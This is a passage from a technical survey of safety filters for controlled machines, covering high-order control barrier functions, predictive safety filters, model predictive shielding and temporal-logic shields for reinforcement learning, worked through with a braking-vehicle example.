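*High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points out that only the intersection of the sets is invariant, so the guarantee here covers only states that satisfy v ≤ α₁s as well as s ≥ 0. A vehicle at 12 metres and 10 m/s is in the intersection only if α₁ is at least about 0.83. Xiao and Belta note that a suitable α₁ exists for nearly every starting state. One exception is a system that is already on the edge of the safe set and moving outwards.

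Ames and colleagues use the special case with straight lines, called an exponential control barrier function, for a simulated two-legged robot walking on stepping stones. The robot must place its foot on a stone at the end of each step, but a barrier condition must hold at every instant. Ames and colleagues therefore keep the swinging foot inside one circle and outside another, chosen so that a foot between them can only land on the stone. Both conditions are on the foot's position and have relative degree two. In the simulation, both barrier functions stayed non-negative as the robot walked over stones at varying distances.

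The construction breaks down at states where the command drops out of the condition. Suppose a cart has to stay within 1 metre of the middle of a track and the designer chooses h = 1 - x². The second derivative of h is -2v² - 2xu, so the command u has no effect on it at x = 0. If the cart crosses the middle fast enough, no command satisfies the condition, even if the brakes could easily stop the cart before the 1-metre limit. *Rectified Control Barrier Functions for High-Order Safety Constraints* (2024) finds that functions with such gaps in their relative degree often fail to be high-order barrier functions. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) gives a system for which no function can both keep the output within its margin and meet the definition.

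### Demanding more braking than exists

The derivation for h = s has so far ignored the limits of the brakes. With α₁ = 1, the filter keeps v at or below s. At the boundary, where v = s, the command must satisfy u ≤ -v, whatever α₂ is. At 10 metres and 10 m/s, the filter would have to brake at 10 m/s², twice the vehicle's maximum deceleration, so the quadratic program is infeasible.

On the boundary v = s, a vehicle moving at between 5 and 10 m/s can still stop in time, but the program requires stronger braking than the vehicle can produce. Above 10 m/s, the set contains states from which the vehicle can't stop in time. For example, at 12 metres and 12 m/s it would need 14.4 metres to stop.

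The program can also become infeasible after starting from a state where it had a solution. With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 5, the acceleration limit at 12 metres from the wall and 10 m/s is zero, so the filter lets the vehicle coast. About 0.16 seconds later, the filter requires braking at more than 5 m/s², which the vehicle can't do, and the program has no solution. The vehicle is then 10.4 metres from the wall at 9.5 m/s and needs only 9.1 metres to stop. An infeasible program therefore doesn't always mean that failure is unavoidable.

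Xiao and Belta propose scaling down the class-K functions until the conflict disappears. With α₁ = 0.5, the required braking on the boundary is at most 5 m/s² at speeds up to 10 m/s. But the vehicle must then stay 20 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, although it could stop in 10, and 4 metres away at 2 m/s, although it could stop in 0.4. A curved function avoids this extra distance. If α₁(s) is √(10s), the restriction v ≤ √(10s) is the stopping-distance rule again, and the required braking on the boundary is exactly 5 m/s² at every speed. However, this function is infinitely steep at the wall, and Xiao and Belta's definition requires a differentiable function. In their cruise-control simulations with square-root, linear and quadratic functions, the results depended heavily on which function was used.

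Zhao and colleagues attribute infeasibility to weak actuators, to barrier functions derived from geometry without regard to the dynamics, and to badly chosen parameters. They add that barrier functions can conflict even when each is feasible on its own. For example, the barrier function for the wall might require braking at 4 m/s² or more, while a second one, protecting the vehicle from a truck close behind, allows at most 3 m/s².

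### Keeping the program solvable

The most direct remedy is to build h from a manoeuvre the machine can perform. Ames and colleagues start with a fixed controller, such as hard braking or a swerve, and a function ρ that is non-negative in the permitted states. They set h(x) to the smallest value ρ takes if the machine starts at x and carries out the manoeuvre from then on. For the vehicle, with ρ = s, full braking gives h = s - v²/10 and braking at 4 m/s² gives h = s - v²/8. Engineers call such a function a backup control barrier function.

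Inside the safe set, such a program always has a solution, because the manoeuvre's own command satisfies the condition. As the machine carries out the manoeuvre, h is the minimum over the part of the same path that remains, so h can't decrease.

The size of the safe set depends on the backup manoeuvre. Wabersich and colleagues cite a comparison in which a well-designed backup controller produced sets close to the maximal one. The method also needs the gradient of h, so the filter has to work out how the whole manoeuvre would change if it started from a slightly different state. Doing this by trial takes at least one extra simulation per state variable at every control step. Ames and colleagues warn that this becomes difficult as the number of variables grows.

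A value function V from reachability analysis can also serve as a feasible barrier function. In any state of the maximal safe set where V has a gradient, the best command keeps V from falling, so it satisfies the barrier condition for every α. The resulting filter keeps the largest possible safe set and corrects commands gradually, as Borquez and colleagues' filter did on their wheeled robot. The designer still has to compute V, which limits the number of state variables, and V can still have kinks. Wabersich and colleagues describe work that puts α directly into the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, but regard the smoothness of the resulting functions as an open question.

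If the dynamics are polynomial, a computer can also search for h among polynomials. Ames and colleagues express the requirements by making certain polynomials sums of squares, so they are never negative. The unknowns multiply each other, so the search fixes some of them, solves for the rest and then swaps the two groups. The resulting safe set may be smaller than necessary. A later section covers methods that learn h from data.

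Adding a slack variable δ takes the least effort. The designer relaxes the condition to dh/dt ≥ -αh - δ and adds a penalty pδ² to the objective. The program then always has a solution, but that solution may violate the safety condition. For example, if the vehicle starts 8 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, it still hits the wall, however large p is.

A quadratic penalty also weakens the filter when a fully safe command exists. Suppose the controller coasts at 12 metres and 10 m/s with α = 1, where the strict program brakes at 4 m/s². With p = 1, the relaxed program brakes at only 3.2 m/s², because allowing a small violation adds less to the objective than the last bit of correction would. With p = 10, it brakes at 3.9 m/s². For predictive filters, Wabersich and colleagues add a penalty proportional to the violation. If its weight is large enough, the slack stays at zero whenever the strict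 problem has a solution. Ames and colleagues put the slack on a different constraint, one that drives the system towards its goal, so the filter sacrifices progress rather than safety when the two conflict.

### Stuck behind an obstacle

Even a program that is always feasible optimizes only for the present instant. This can make the total correction larger, as in the pendulum comparison, and can also bring a robot to a permanent stop.

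Suppose a robot can move at any commanded velocity and its goal is 4 metres away. A round obstacle with a radius of 1 metre lies directly between them, with its centre 3 metres from the goal, so the robot is touching it. The controller commands a velocity straight at the goal. The filter removes the part of that velocity that points into the obstacle, which in this case is all of it. The robot therefore stays where it is, safe but unable to reach the goal. Control theorists call such a point an undesired equilibrium.

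Whether the robot can escape depends on the controller. Suppose it commands k₁ times the remaining distance along the line to the goal and k₂ times the sideways offset from that line. If the robot is slightly off the line, the forward command makes it slide outwards around the obstacle, while the sideways command pulls it back towards the line. For this obstacle, the outward push is stronger if k₂ is less than 4k₁, and even a slight disturbance then frees the robot. If k₂ is more than 4k₁, the equilibrium is stable, so the robot returns to it after any small disturbance and gets stuck there from a whole region of starting points.

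*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stable equilibria of this kind can exist for a large class of controllers and filter settings, even when the safe set is convex, with no obstacle to go around. It also shows that filtered systems can circle forever or move off without bound. Its analysis reduces the search for undesired equilibria to solving an algebraic equation, which a designer can do before running the machine.

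### Variables that the barrier leaves out

Choi and colleagues examine a failure worse than standing still, in which the filter drives some state variables to infinity while h stays non-negative. This can happen because a barrier condition controls only h and its first few derivatives. If the system has more state variables than that, the rest evolve on their own.

Their simplest example has three state variables:

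dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = u, dx₃/dt = 3x₁ + x₂ + ax₃

The filter has to keep x₁ non-negative. Without the filter, the controller brings the system to rest for both a = -1 and a = 1. With it, the system still settles when a = -1, but when a = 1, x₃ grows without limit even though x₁ stays non-negative. This happens because x₃ grows by itself when a = 1, and only a negative value of 3x₁ + x₂ can bring it back down. The filter's settings keep both x₁ and 2x₁ + x₂ non-negative, so their sum, 3x₁ + x₂, is never negative. Choi and colleagues conclude that a designer must not use the filter in this case.

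However, the problem here arises because the designer left x₃ out of the failure set, not because of the filter. With a = 1, the difference x₃ - x₁ changes at the rate (x₃ - x₁) + 4x₁. If the difference starts positive, it grows exponentially under any controller that keeps x₁ non-negative, so even a perfect filter for the same requirement would not prevent this growth.

Choi and colleagues identify such cases by adapting the minimum-phase condition from classical control theory. Their version requires that the non-negative signals allowed by the barrier condition be enough to stabilise the remaining variables. For linear systems with one command, this is possible only if those variables are stable by themselves, but nonlinear systems are less restricted. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, the filter kept the pole within 60 degrees of upright while the cart drifted away. A more cautious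 filter setting can make this drift worse. A command designed to stabilise the cart as well stopped the drift when the barrier's decay constant was 10, but not at the more cautious value of 2.

The result is of limited use for a learned controller, because it shows only that some command satisfying the barrier condition keeps everything bounded. The filter passes any command that satisfies the condition, including those that don't keep everything bounded. In a second cart-pole simulation, with an additional motor at the pole, Choi and colleagues added a constraint that stabilises the cart. The pole then reached its target angle and the cart stopped drifting. Their theory assumes no limits on the command, and they note that real limits may make it impossible to stabilise the remaining variables.

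### Optimising the controller and the filter together

As the obstacle example showed, changing the controller can turn a trap into a point from which the robot escapes. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) automate this in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*. They adjust the controller's gains, the constant α and the weights in the filter's objective together, but leave h, and therefore the safe set, unchanged. In each round, they simulate the filtered system from 512 random starting points, score each run by how close it stays to the goal and how close it ends up, and change the parameters to improve the average score. Every update must also keep the controller stable without the filter, so they can stop at any point and still have a usable controller.

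They tested the method on a simulated robot moving in a plane. When the robot had to stay inside a disk, the initial design had two undesired equilibria on the edge, one of them stable. They observed no undesired equilibria after optimisation. With a single round obstacle, optimisation removed the stable undesired equilibrium, and the robot's paths suggested that one unstable equilibrium remained. Theory predicts that at least one must remain, because the obstacle leaves a hole in the safe set. With five elliptical obstacles inside a rectangular workspace, the initial design had three stable undesired equilibria. After optimisation, all the remaining undesired equilibria were unstable, and the robot reached the goal from every sampled starting point.

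For that last test, Chen and colleagues merged all the barrier functions into a smooth approximation of their minimum, which never exceeds the true minimum. The filter then has one constraint and a closed-form solution that the optimiser can easily differentiate through.

The results show that the undesired equilibria depend partly on design choices that an optimiser can improve. But the robot could change to any velocity instantly, the controller was a 2-by-2 matrix of gains, and the evidence for convergence comes from sampled runs. The approach also makes the filter less modular. If an engineer replaces the controller, the robot still avoids the obstacles, but it may get stuck behind one until the engineer repeats the optimisation.

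## Checking each command against a predicted backup plan

A predictive safety filter needs only a small set of states that the designer already knows to be safe, such as standing still, whereas a reachability filter needs a value for every state on a grid and a barrier filter needs a function that describes the whole safe set. At every step, the predictive filter searches for a plan that begins with the proposed command, or one close to it, and ends in that small set. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a review, describes this as shifting the work from computing a set in advance to solving an optimisation problem while the machine runs.

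### The search for a plan

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, introduced the filter for nonlinear systems. It borrows from model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first command and then plans again from the new state. An ordinary predictive controller looks for the plan that does the task best. The filter instead solves

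minimise |u₀ - u_des|² over u₀, u₁, ..., u_(N-1)
subject to
x₀ = the current state
x_(i+1) = f(x_i, u_i) for i = 0, ..., N-1
x_i outside the failure set and u_i within its limits for i = 0, ..., N-1
x_N in the terminal set

The horizon, N, is the number of planned steps. Only the first command appears in the objective, and the later ones can be anything that meets the constraints because they serve only to show that a way to safety exists. If the controller's command u_des can begin a valid plan, the minimum is zero and the command passes unchanged. Otherwise, the filter outputs the nearest command that can begin one.

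The terminal set must be a safe set, and the designer needs a terminal controller that keeps the machine inside it. For the braking vehicle, the simplest terminal set is the states where it is stopped in front of the wall, and the terminal controller holds the brakes.

The ideal filter of Wabersich and colleagues minimises the total deviation, while the predictive filter minimises only the first term of that total. The predictive filter uses the terminal set so that a finite problem can cover the infinite future.

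Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, add a further term to the objective that penalises rapid changes between successive commands, which reduces jitter near the edge of the safe set. The term may make the filter slightly alter a command that was already safe, so they give it a much smaller weight than the deviation from the desired command.

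Suppose the vehicle is 12 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, and the filter now plans in steps of 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1. If the controller commands zero acceleration, the vehicle will be 7 metres from the wall after one step and still need 10 metres to stop. No plan can start with this command, so the filter rejects it. (With steps of 0.1 seconds, it would have passed.) If the first command is u and full braking follows, the vehicle has a gap of 7 - 0.125u and a speed of 10 + 0.5u when full braking starts. It stops in time if

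7 - 0.125u ≥ (10 + 0.5u)²/10

which holds for every u from -5 to about -2.85 m/s². The filter therefore outputs -2.85. After half a second, the vehicle is 7.36 metres from the wall at 8.58 m/s, and full braking will bring it to rest just as it touches the wall.

### Why the next plan always exists

This kind of filter needs recursive feasibility, which means that if a backup plan exists now, one will exist at every later step. Without this property, the filter could accept a command and then find no plan at the next step. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, prove recursive feasibility by constructing the next plan from the current one.

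Suppose the filter has found commands u₀, ..., u_(N-1) that lead through the states x₁, ..., x_N. The machine carries out u₀ and, if the model is exact, arrives at x₁. The remaining commands, followed by the terminal controller's command at x_N, form a new N-step plan. Its states up to x_(N-1) meet the constraints because they belonged to the old plan. The state x_N meets them because it lies in the terminal set, and the added command keeps the machine in that set. The new plan therefore satisfies every constraint, and the argument repeats at the next step.

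For the vehicle, the remaining plan is full braking, and the added command holds the brakes for another half second. The filter can always fall back on this plan, but it first looks for one closer to any new command the controller proposes.

The proof requires an exact model, an invariant terminal set and a valid plan at the start. It doesn't require the plan to be optimal, and it doesn't use the controller's next command, because u_des appears only in the objective and not in the constraints. Tube methods replace the exact model with a disturbance bound by keeping a set of possible trajectories clear of failure. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) proves recursive feasibility for a learned model under assumptions about its uncertainty.

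The states from which a backup plan exists therefore form a safe set. The filter's guarantee covers exactly this set, although the filter never computes it.

### How far ahead the filter must look

The horizon and the terminal set determine the size of the safe set. The table gives the mildest command that the filter accepts at 12 metres and 10 m/s for two terminal sets. The second terminal set contains every state from which braking at 4 m/s² is enough to stop.

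| Horizon | Terminal set: standing still | Terminal set: s ≥ v²/8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | no plan | -4.45 m/s² |
| 1 s | no plan | -3.68 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | no plan | -3.15 m/s² |
| 2 s | -5 m/s² | -2.88 m/s² |
| 2.5 s | -2.85 m/s² | -2.85 m/s² |

Full braking from 10 m/s takes 2 seconds, so with a horizon of 1.5 seconds no plan can end with the vehicle at rest, even though it could stop 2 metres short of the wall. With a horizon of exactly 2 seconds, the only valid plan is to brake fully at once. With 2.5 seconds, only the wall limits the command.

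A short horizon limits the vehicle's speed even when no obstacle is near. With a 2-second horizon and the wall a kilometre away, the filter would still brake the vehicle from 10 to 7.5 m/s, because at any higher speed, the half second spent on the next command would leave too little time to stop within the horizon.

The larger terminal set largely removes this problem. The vehicle's present state lies outside it, since 10 m/s would require 12.5 metres, but a single planned step brings it inside. Tearle and colleagues describe the same choice for a racing car, where either a longer horizon or a larger terminal set makes the filter less restrictive. A longer horizon adds computing time at every step, whereas the designer does the extra work for a larger terminal set only once, before the machine runs.

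### Building and enlarging the terminal set

For most machines, the designer begins with a steady state, such as hovering or driving along the centre of a lane. A linear model approximates the dynamics well near that state. Wabersich and Zeilinger use this model to compute a linear controller and an ellipsoid around the steady state within which the controller keeps the machine's state. They find both by solving one convex optimisation problem, which makes the ellipsoid as large as the limits on state and command allow.

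This ellipsoid may be too large because the true dynamics are not linear. A second optimisation therefore uses the nonlinear model to find the state in the ellipsoid from which the controller would take the machine furthest out. If the machine would leave the ellipsoid from that state, the designer shrinks the ellipsoid and searches again.

Tearle and colleagues needed more than one steady state, because a car following a bend steers differently from a car on a straight. They chose 21 curvatures covering all the bends on their track and computed one controller and one ellipsoid shape that work for all of them. They ran the search for a counterexample from 1,000 random starting points and found none. This is good evidence but not a proof, because each search finds only a local worst case. Their set is invariant only while the curvature stays constant. The steady state jumps where one bend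 meets the next, and they rely on the car handling this in practice, as it did in their trials with a miniature car.

Finding a safe terminal state is even harder when the surroundings change, because standing still is safe in front of a wall but not in the path of an approaching truck. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) identifies constructing a valid terminal set at run time as the main difficulty for a robot in such an environment. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) adds that a numerically approximated set is generally not invariant. The proof of recursive feasibility then fails at its last step, because there may be no command that keeps the machine in the set after the plan ends.

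### Simulating one fixed fallback policy

Searching over all plans takes a lot of computation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) avoids the search by fixing the fallback policy in advance. The filter simulates one step of the learned controller and then up to N steps of the fallback. It applies the learned controller's command if the simulated machine reaches the terminal set without a failure on the way, and otherwise applies the fallback's command. Although the method is called shielding, it simulates a continuous model rather than computing a shield from a finite one.

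Safety follows by the same induction as for any filter that keeps its fallback available. Computing time grows only linearly with N. If the simulation takes too long, the filter can stop it and treat the command as unsafe, which reduces performance but not safety.

For the braking vehicle with full braking as the fallback, this filter passes the same commands as the predictive filter, provided the horizon is long enough. However, the two replace rejected commands differently. When the controller coasts at 12 metres, shielding brakes at 5 m/s² and the predictive filter at 2.85 m/s². If the vehicle could also steer, and had room to swerve around an obstacle but not to stop, the predictive filter would pass a command that a filter with a braking fallback would reject. Hsu and colleagues note that shielding becomes the perfect filter if its fallback is the best possible policy and its terminal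 set is the maximal safe set.

Bastani's fallback has two parts. A recovery policy, which may be a trained network, tries to bring the machine to a resting state, and an equilibrium policy then keeps it there. The equilibrium policy needs more care when the resting state is unstable, as with a pole balanced upright, which falls after the slightest push. For the pole, Bastani uses a feedback controller and computes a region around the upright position in which the controller provably keeps it. The proof applies to polynomial dynamics, and he used a polynomial approximation of the cart-pole, so the guarantee doesn't strictly hold for the cart-pole's actual equations.

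In his simulation, a cart had to move to the right while keeping its pole within 0.15 radians of upright. Over runs of the length used in training, the learned policy was safe without a filter, and adding one only made it slower. Over runs five times as long, almost none of the states the policy visited were safe without the filter, but all of them were safe with it. A version of the filter without the recovery policy was just as safe, but the cart hardly moved because it could never leave the region that the equilibrium policy protects.

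A fixed fallback can also keep a robot from finishing its task. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that has to pass through an opening in a rotating wall. The fallback pushes the robot back each time it approaches, and in the hardest version, which has two walls, most runs still hadn't passed the first by the end of training. The paper's method replaces the fallback's command with the first step of a short plan that also makes progress on the task. The planner may only use states from which the original fallback would still work, and if it finds no plan, the filter applies that fallback.

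On eight simulated tasks with moving obstacles, this filter intervened 76% less often than ordinary shielding. The per-task results average about 21 interventions per episode, against 90 for ordinary shielding, although the paper's text gives 24.7 and 124.1. Part of the improvement comes from training, since the policy also learns from the planner's actions. When the planner was needed, it took 0.4 seconds per step in unoptimised code, which is too slow for a vehicle that needs a command every 0.1 seconds.

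### When the solver finds no plan

With linear dynamics and flat-sided constraints, the predictive filter solves a quadratic program like the barrier filter's, but with more unknowns. Nonlinear dynamics or obstacles usually make the problem non-convex and harder to solve. The solver then finds a local solution, a plan that no small change would improve. For example, plans that pass an obstacle on the left are separate from those that pass it on the right, so a solver that starts from a plan on the left will usually return another one on the left, even if a plan on the right would fit the controller's command better.

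A local solution is enough for safety, because the proof requires only a plan that meets the constraints, though the correction may be larger than necessary. A more serious problem is that the solver may fail to find a valid plan when one exists, or may not finish in time.

If the filter cannot solve the full problem, it can fall back on its last valid plan. In Wabersich and Zeilinger's procedure, it first tries to solve the problem again with a horizon one step shorter. The rest of the old plan is a known solution to this shorter problem, so the machine can follow it even if the solver returns nothing. The horizon shrinks by another step each time the full problem remains unsolved. When it reaches zero, the machine is in the terminal set and the terminal controller takes over. Hsu and colleagues note that filters also commonly use the old plan as the solver's starting guess, which speeds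 up the search.

This procedure also allows a looser terminal set, which the machine may leave again as long as the terminal controller prevents failure forever after the machine first enters it. Wabersich and Zeilinger use such a set for a simulated pendulum that has to swing up without passing the upright position by more than 5 degrees. Their set contains the states within 30 degrees of hanging straight down, at speeds of up to 30 degrees per second, and the terminal controller switches the motor off. A pendulum moving outwards at the edge of this set leaves it briefly but stays far from the forbidden angles. With the filter, the controller learned to swing the pendulum up in eight attempts, about 30 seconds in all, without breaking the limits.

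Following an old plan protects against a failing solver but not against a wrong model. The plan starts from the state the model predicted, so its remaining commands may no longer be safe if a gust has pushed the machine elsewhere.

Fast solvers make long horizons practical for small models. Tearle and colleagues used a laptop to compute a 60-step plan 80 times a second for a car model with six state variables. Their solver reaches this speed by improving the previous plan once per cycle instead of iterating to convergence, so the plan may meet the constraints only approximately.

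### Returning after a violation

Sometimes no backup plan exists, for example after a gust stronger than the designer allowed for. As with a barrier filter, the designer can relax the constraints with slack variables and penalise their use. Tearle and colleagues relax both the track limits and the terminal set this way. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* warns that a relaxed terminal constraint guarantees neither safety nor recursive feasibility, because the machine may leave the terminal set and later break a constraint that matters.

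Wabersich and Zeilinger first consider a simple two-stage filter. It computes the smallest total violation that any plan needs, then finds the command nearest to the desired one among the plans with that total. If a plan without violations exists, this gives the same result as the strict filter. If not, the filter still returns a command, but nothing ensures that the machine ever gets back to the safe set. Suppose the best plan for a car exceeds the lane limit by 0.3 metres at its second step. One step later, the rest of that plan still includes the 0.3-metre violation. Because the total has not fallen, the filter could keep choosing new plans that postpone the return.

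Their remedy has two parts. First, the constraints become slightly stricter with each step into the future. If the limit tightens by 0.01 metres per step, a state that exceeds its limit by 0.3 metres at the second step of a plan exceeds it by only 0.29 metres when it moves up to the first. The total violation then falls from step to step. Second, to handle plans that end outside the terminal set, the designer describes the set with a control barrier function that some command can always bring closer to its safe values, and gives the terminal violation a large enough weight.

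With both parts in place, the smallest total violation is itself a control barrier function, called a predictive control barrier function. Its value is zero where a plan without violations exists and positive elsewhere. The filter shrinks this value towards zero, provided the machine starts within a certain region around the safe set and no further disturbances occur. The safe set becomes somewhat smaller, because even plans without violations must now meet the stricter constraints.

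The method was tested on a simulated car travelling at about 5 m/s, which had to stay within 2 metres of the centre of its lane. The filter planned 50 steps ahead, each lasting 0.05 seconds. Every simulated run that started at the outer edge of the recovery region, well beyond the lane limits, returned to the safe set. The theory does not limit how long the return can take, and the method is useful only for limits that a machine can cross without being destroyed.

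### Controllers that propose several manoeuvres

The filters described so far compare their plan with a single proposal. But many learned controllers produce several candidate manoeuvres, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, and assign a probability to each. A filter that receives only the most probable manoeuvre will keep its plan close to that manoeuvre even when an obstacle makes it impossible to complete.

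Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, give the filter all the candidates at once. They describe the controller's output as a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped peaks over whole trajectories. Each peak is centred on one manoeuvre, and its weight reflects how strongly the controller prefers that manoeuvre. The filter then solves

minimise -log( α₁p₁(x) + ... + α_M p_M(x) )

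over all trajectories x that meet the constraints, where p_m is the bell curve of manoeuvre m and α_m its weight. If a wall cuts off the highest peak, the best remaining trajectory may lie near another one, and the filter can move there without a separate rule for switching. The number of unknowns doesn't depend on the number of manoeuvres. However, the filter now takes part in choosing the manoeuvre, which goes beyond checking a single command.

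The tests simulated parking in a 30 by 20 metre area with four possible goals and a learned policy for each. In 50 layouts, a wall blocked the side the controller initially preferred, and in another 50 that side was open. The table shows how many of the 50 runs in each set reached any of the goals within 50 seconds.

| Filter | Blocked, 1 s horizon | Blocked, 2 s horizon | Open, 1 s horizon | Open, 2 s horizon |
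|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable manoeuvre only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Each manoeuvre filtered separately, best one chosen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| All manoeuvres in one problem | 48 | 50 | 50 | 49 |

The new filter succeeded in 98 of 100 runs with the shorter horizon and 99 with the longer one. None of the three filters allowed a collision. In the blocked layouts, the filter limited to one manoeuvre kept the vehicle safe, but the vehicle never reached a goal. In the open layouts, that filter's result depended entirely on the horizon, and with a 2-second horizon it did slightly better than the new filter. The advantage of considering every manoeuvre is therefore clearest when the preferred one is blocked or the horizon is short.

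With the 2-second horizon, the new filter took about 80 milliseconds per step on a desktop computer, just within the 100-millisecond control step. Filtering the four manoeuvres separately took 240 to 350 milliseconds, even though the problems ran in parallel. The solver finds only local solutions, and the new filter failed once at this horizon, when a vehicle stalled near an obstacle.

Jun and Joa's problem has no terminal set, and they state that it doesn't guarantee recursive feasibility. The simulation hardly tests this weakness, because its vehicle can drop from any speed to zero within one 0.1-second step and so can nearly always stop in time, whatever state its last plan ended in. A vehicle with a real stopping distance could hit the wall if its plan ended while it was still moving fast.

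## Blocking actions with a shield in reinforcement learning

The filters described so far correct commands that can take any value in a range, such as an acceleration between -5 and +5 m/s². A shield instead uses a finite list of actions and a finite model of the environment. This lets the shield enforce rules about the order and timing of events, and lets a computer find its safe set by exact search. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues took the idea from earlier work on monitoring software at run time and adapted it to learned controllers.

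### From a rule to a safety game

The designer first writes the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators about time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". In one example, a controller opens and closes the inflow valve of a hot-water tank while it learns to save energy. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three one-second steps. For closing, the timing rule is

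G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that. The method covers only safety rules, whose violations always happen at a definite moment. "The tank must be full at some point" is not a safety rule, because no finite history can violate it.

Software translates the rule into an automaton, a state machine that updates at each step and stores only as much of the past as the rule needs, such as how long ago the valve switched. It enters an error state when the rule is broken. The designer supplies a second automaton, the abstraction, which describes what the environment can do. In the tank's abstraction, an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. The abstraction can leave out how much energy the heater uses, but it must include every way the real tank's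 water level can change.

Pairing the states of the two automata gives the states of a two-player game. The environment picks the next observation, the controller picks the next action, and the controller wins if the play never reaches an error state. The winning region is the set of states from which the controller can win whatever the environment does, so it is the maximal safe set of the finite model. To compute it, the software starts with all non-error states and deletes each one in which every action might lead outside the remaining set. It repeats this until no more states need to be deleted. The shield then allows an action only if every possible next state is in the winning region.

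If the environment ever does something the abstraction rules out, the construction counts the game as won. From then on, the shield guarantees nothing.

### A game small enough to solve by hand

Suppose a smaller tank has whole-number levels from 0 (dry) to 5 (overflowing), and levels 1 to 4 are safe. At each step, the level rises by one or stays the same if the valve is open, and falls by one or stays the same if it is closed. After switching, the valve is locked in its new setting for one more step. A state consists of the level, the valve setting and whether the valve is locked, so there are 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 states without a failure.

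The first pass deletes two states because the tank may overflow at the next step from level 4 with the valve locked open, and may run dry from level 1 with the valve locked closed. The second pass deletes nothing, because each of the other 14 states has an action that can only lead to one of those 14. The table shows what the shield allows when the valve is not locked.

| Level | Valve now closed | Valve now open |
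|---|---|---|
| 1 | open it | keep it open |
| 2 | either | keep it open |
| 3 | keep it closed | either |
| 4 | keep it closed | close it |

At level 3, opening a closed valve breaks no rule and can't make the tank overflow at that step. But the level might rise to 4 while the valve is locked open, and the tank might overflow at the next step. The shield therefore blocks the action two steps before the possible failure.

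The game for the full-size tank has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. The shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because up to 6 more litres may flow in before the valve can close again.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, that action would create a risk of breaking the rule whatever the controller did afterwards. The real environment may be less dangerous, so a crude abstraction leads to unnecessary blocking.

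### What coarse cells cost

Because a vehicle's gap and speed vary continuously, the designer has to divide them into cells. The finite model records only which cell the vehicle is in, so the shield has to allow for every state in that cell.

Suppose the cells measure 5 m by 5 m/s and each step lasts 0.5 seconds. A vehicle anywhere in the cell with a gap of 10 to 15 metres and a speed of 5 to 10 m/s can stop in time, since even at 10 m/s it needs only 10 metres. From the worst corner of that cell, 10 metres and 10 m/s, one step of full braking takes the vehicle to 5.6 metres and 7.5 m/s, where it can still just stop. But the cell it is now in, from 5 to 10 metres and 5 to 10 m/s, also includes a gap of 5 metres at 10 m/s, where a collision is unavoidable. The shield must therefore exclude this cell, and as a result also the cell the vehicle came from.

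The losses then spread to every distance. The worst corner of the cell from 15 to 20 metres leads into the cell from 10 to 15 metres, which is already lost, and the same happens to each cell farther out. In the finite model, a vehicle that has slowed from 10 to 7.5 m/s might still be moving at 10 m/s, because both speeds belong to the same cell, so it can brake forever without getting slower. The cells below 5 m/s have the same defect, so this shield would never let the vehicle move towards the wall.

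The problem disappears if one step of full braking always takes the vehicle into a lower speed cell. The table gives the number of cells for gaps up to 100 metres and speeds up to 10 m/s. A speed on a boundary belongs to the lower cell.

| Cell size | Step | Number of cells | Smallest gap allowed at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m by 5 m/s | 0.5 s | 40 | none |
| 5 m by 5 m/s | 1 s | 40 | 15 m |
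| 1 m by 2.5 m/s | 0.5 s | 400 | 12 m |
| 0.1 m by 2.5 m/s | 0.5 s | 4,000 | 10.2 m |

Smaller cells bring the shield close to the true limit of 10 metres, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as in a reachability grid. Designers limit the number of cells by modelling only what the rule refers to. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. Alshiekh and colleagues' controller learned from screen images, while the shield used only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board. With the shield, the controller never broke the rule and scored about the same as without it.

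### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A preemptive shield gives the controller a list of allowed actions before it chooses. Later papers call this pre-shielding or action masking. It needs a learning algorithm that can handle a changing list of actions. A post-posed shield lets the controller choose freely and replaces the action if it is unsafe. This works with any controller, including one that has finished training, but the shield has to choose the replacement.

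In the basic version of Alshiekh and colleagues' shield, the shield replaces an unsafe action with an arbitrary safe one. In a refined version, the controller ranks several actions and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. They tested both versions in a grid where a robot had to avoid a moving opponent. Only a controller that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the best path.

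Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a shield that intervenes only at the last moment can make a robot oscillate at the edge of the safe set or get stuck. The switching and barrier filters had the same two problems. Their shield checks whether the controller's preferred actions would stay safe over the next several steps. If not, it simulates those steps with its corrections, updates a temporary copy of the controller's action values and chooses the next action from that copy. A final check still blocks any unsafe action, so an inaccurate simulation can reduce performance but not safety. The method finds the best safe behaviour only if the model is complete, the environment doesn't change and the lookahead covers every reachable state.

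### Allowing a small risk

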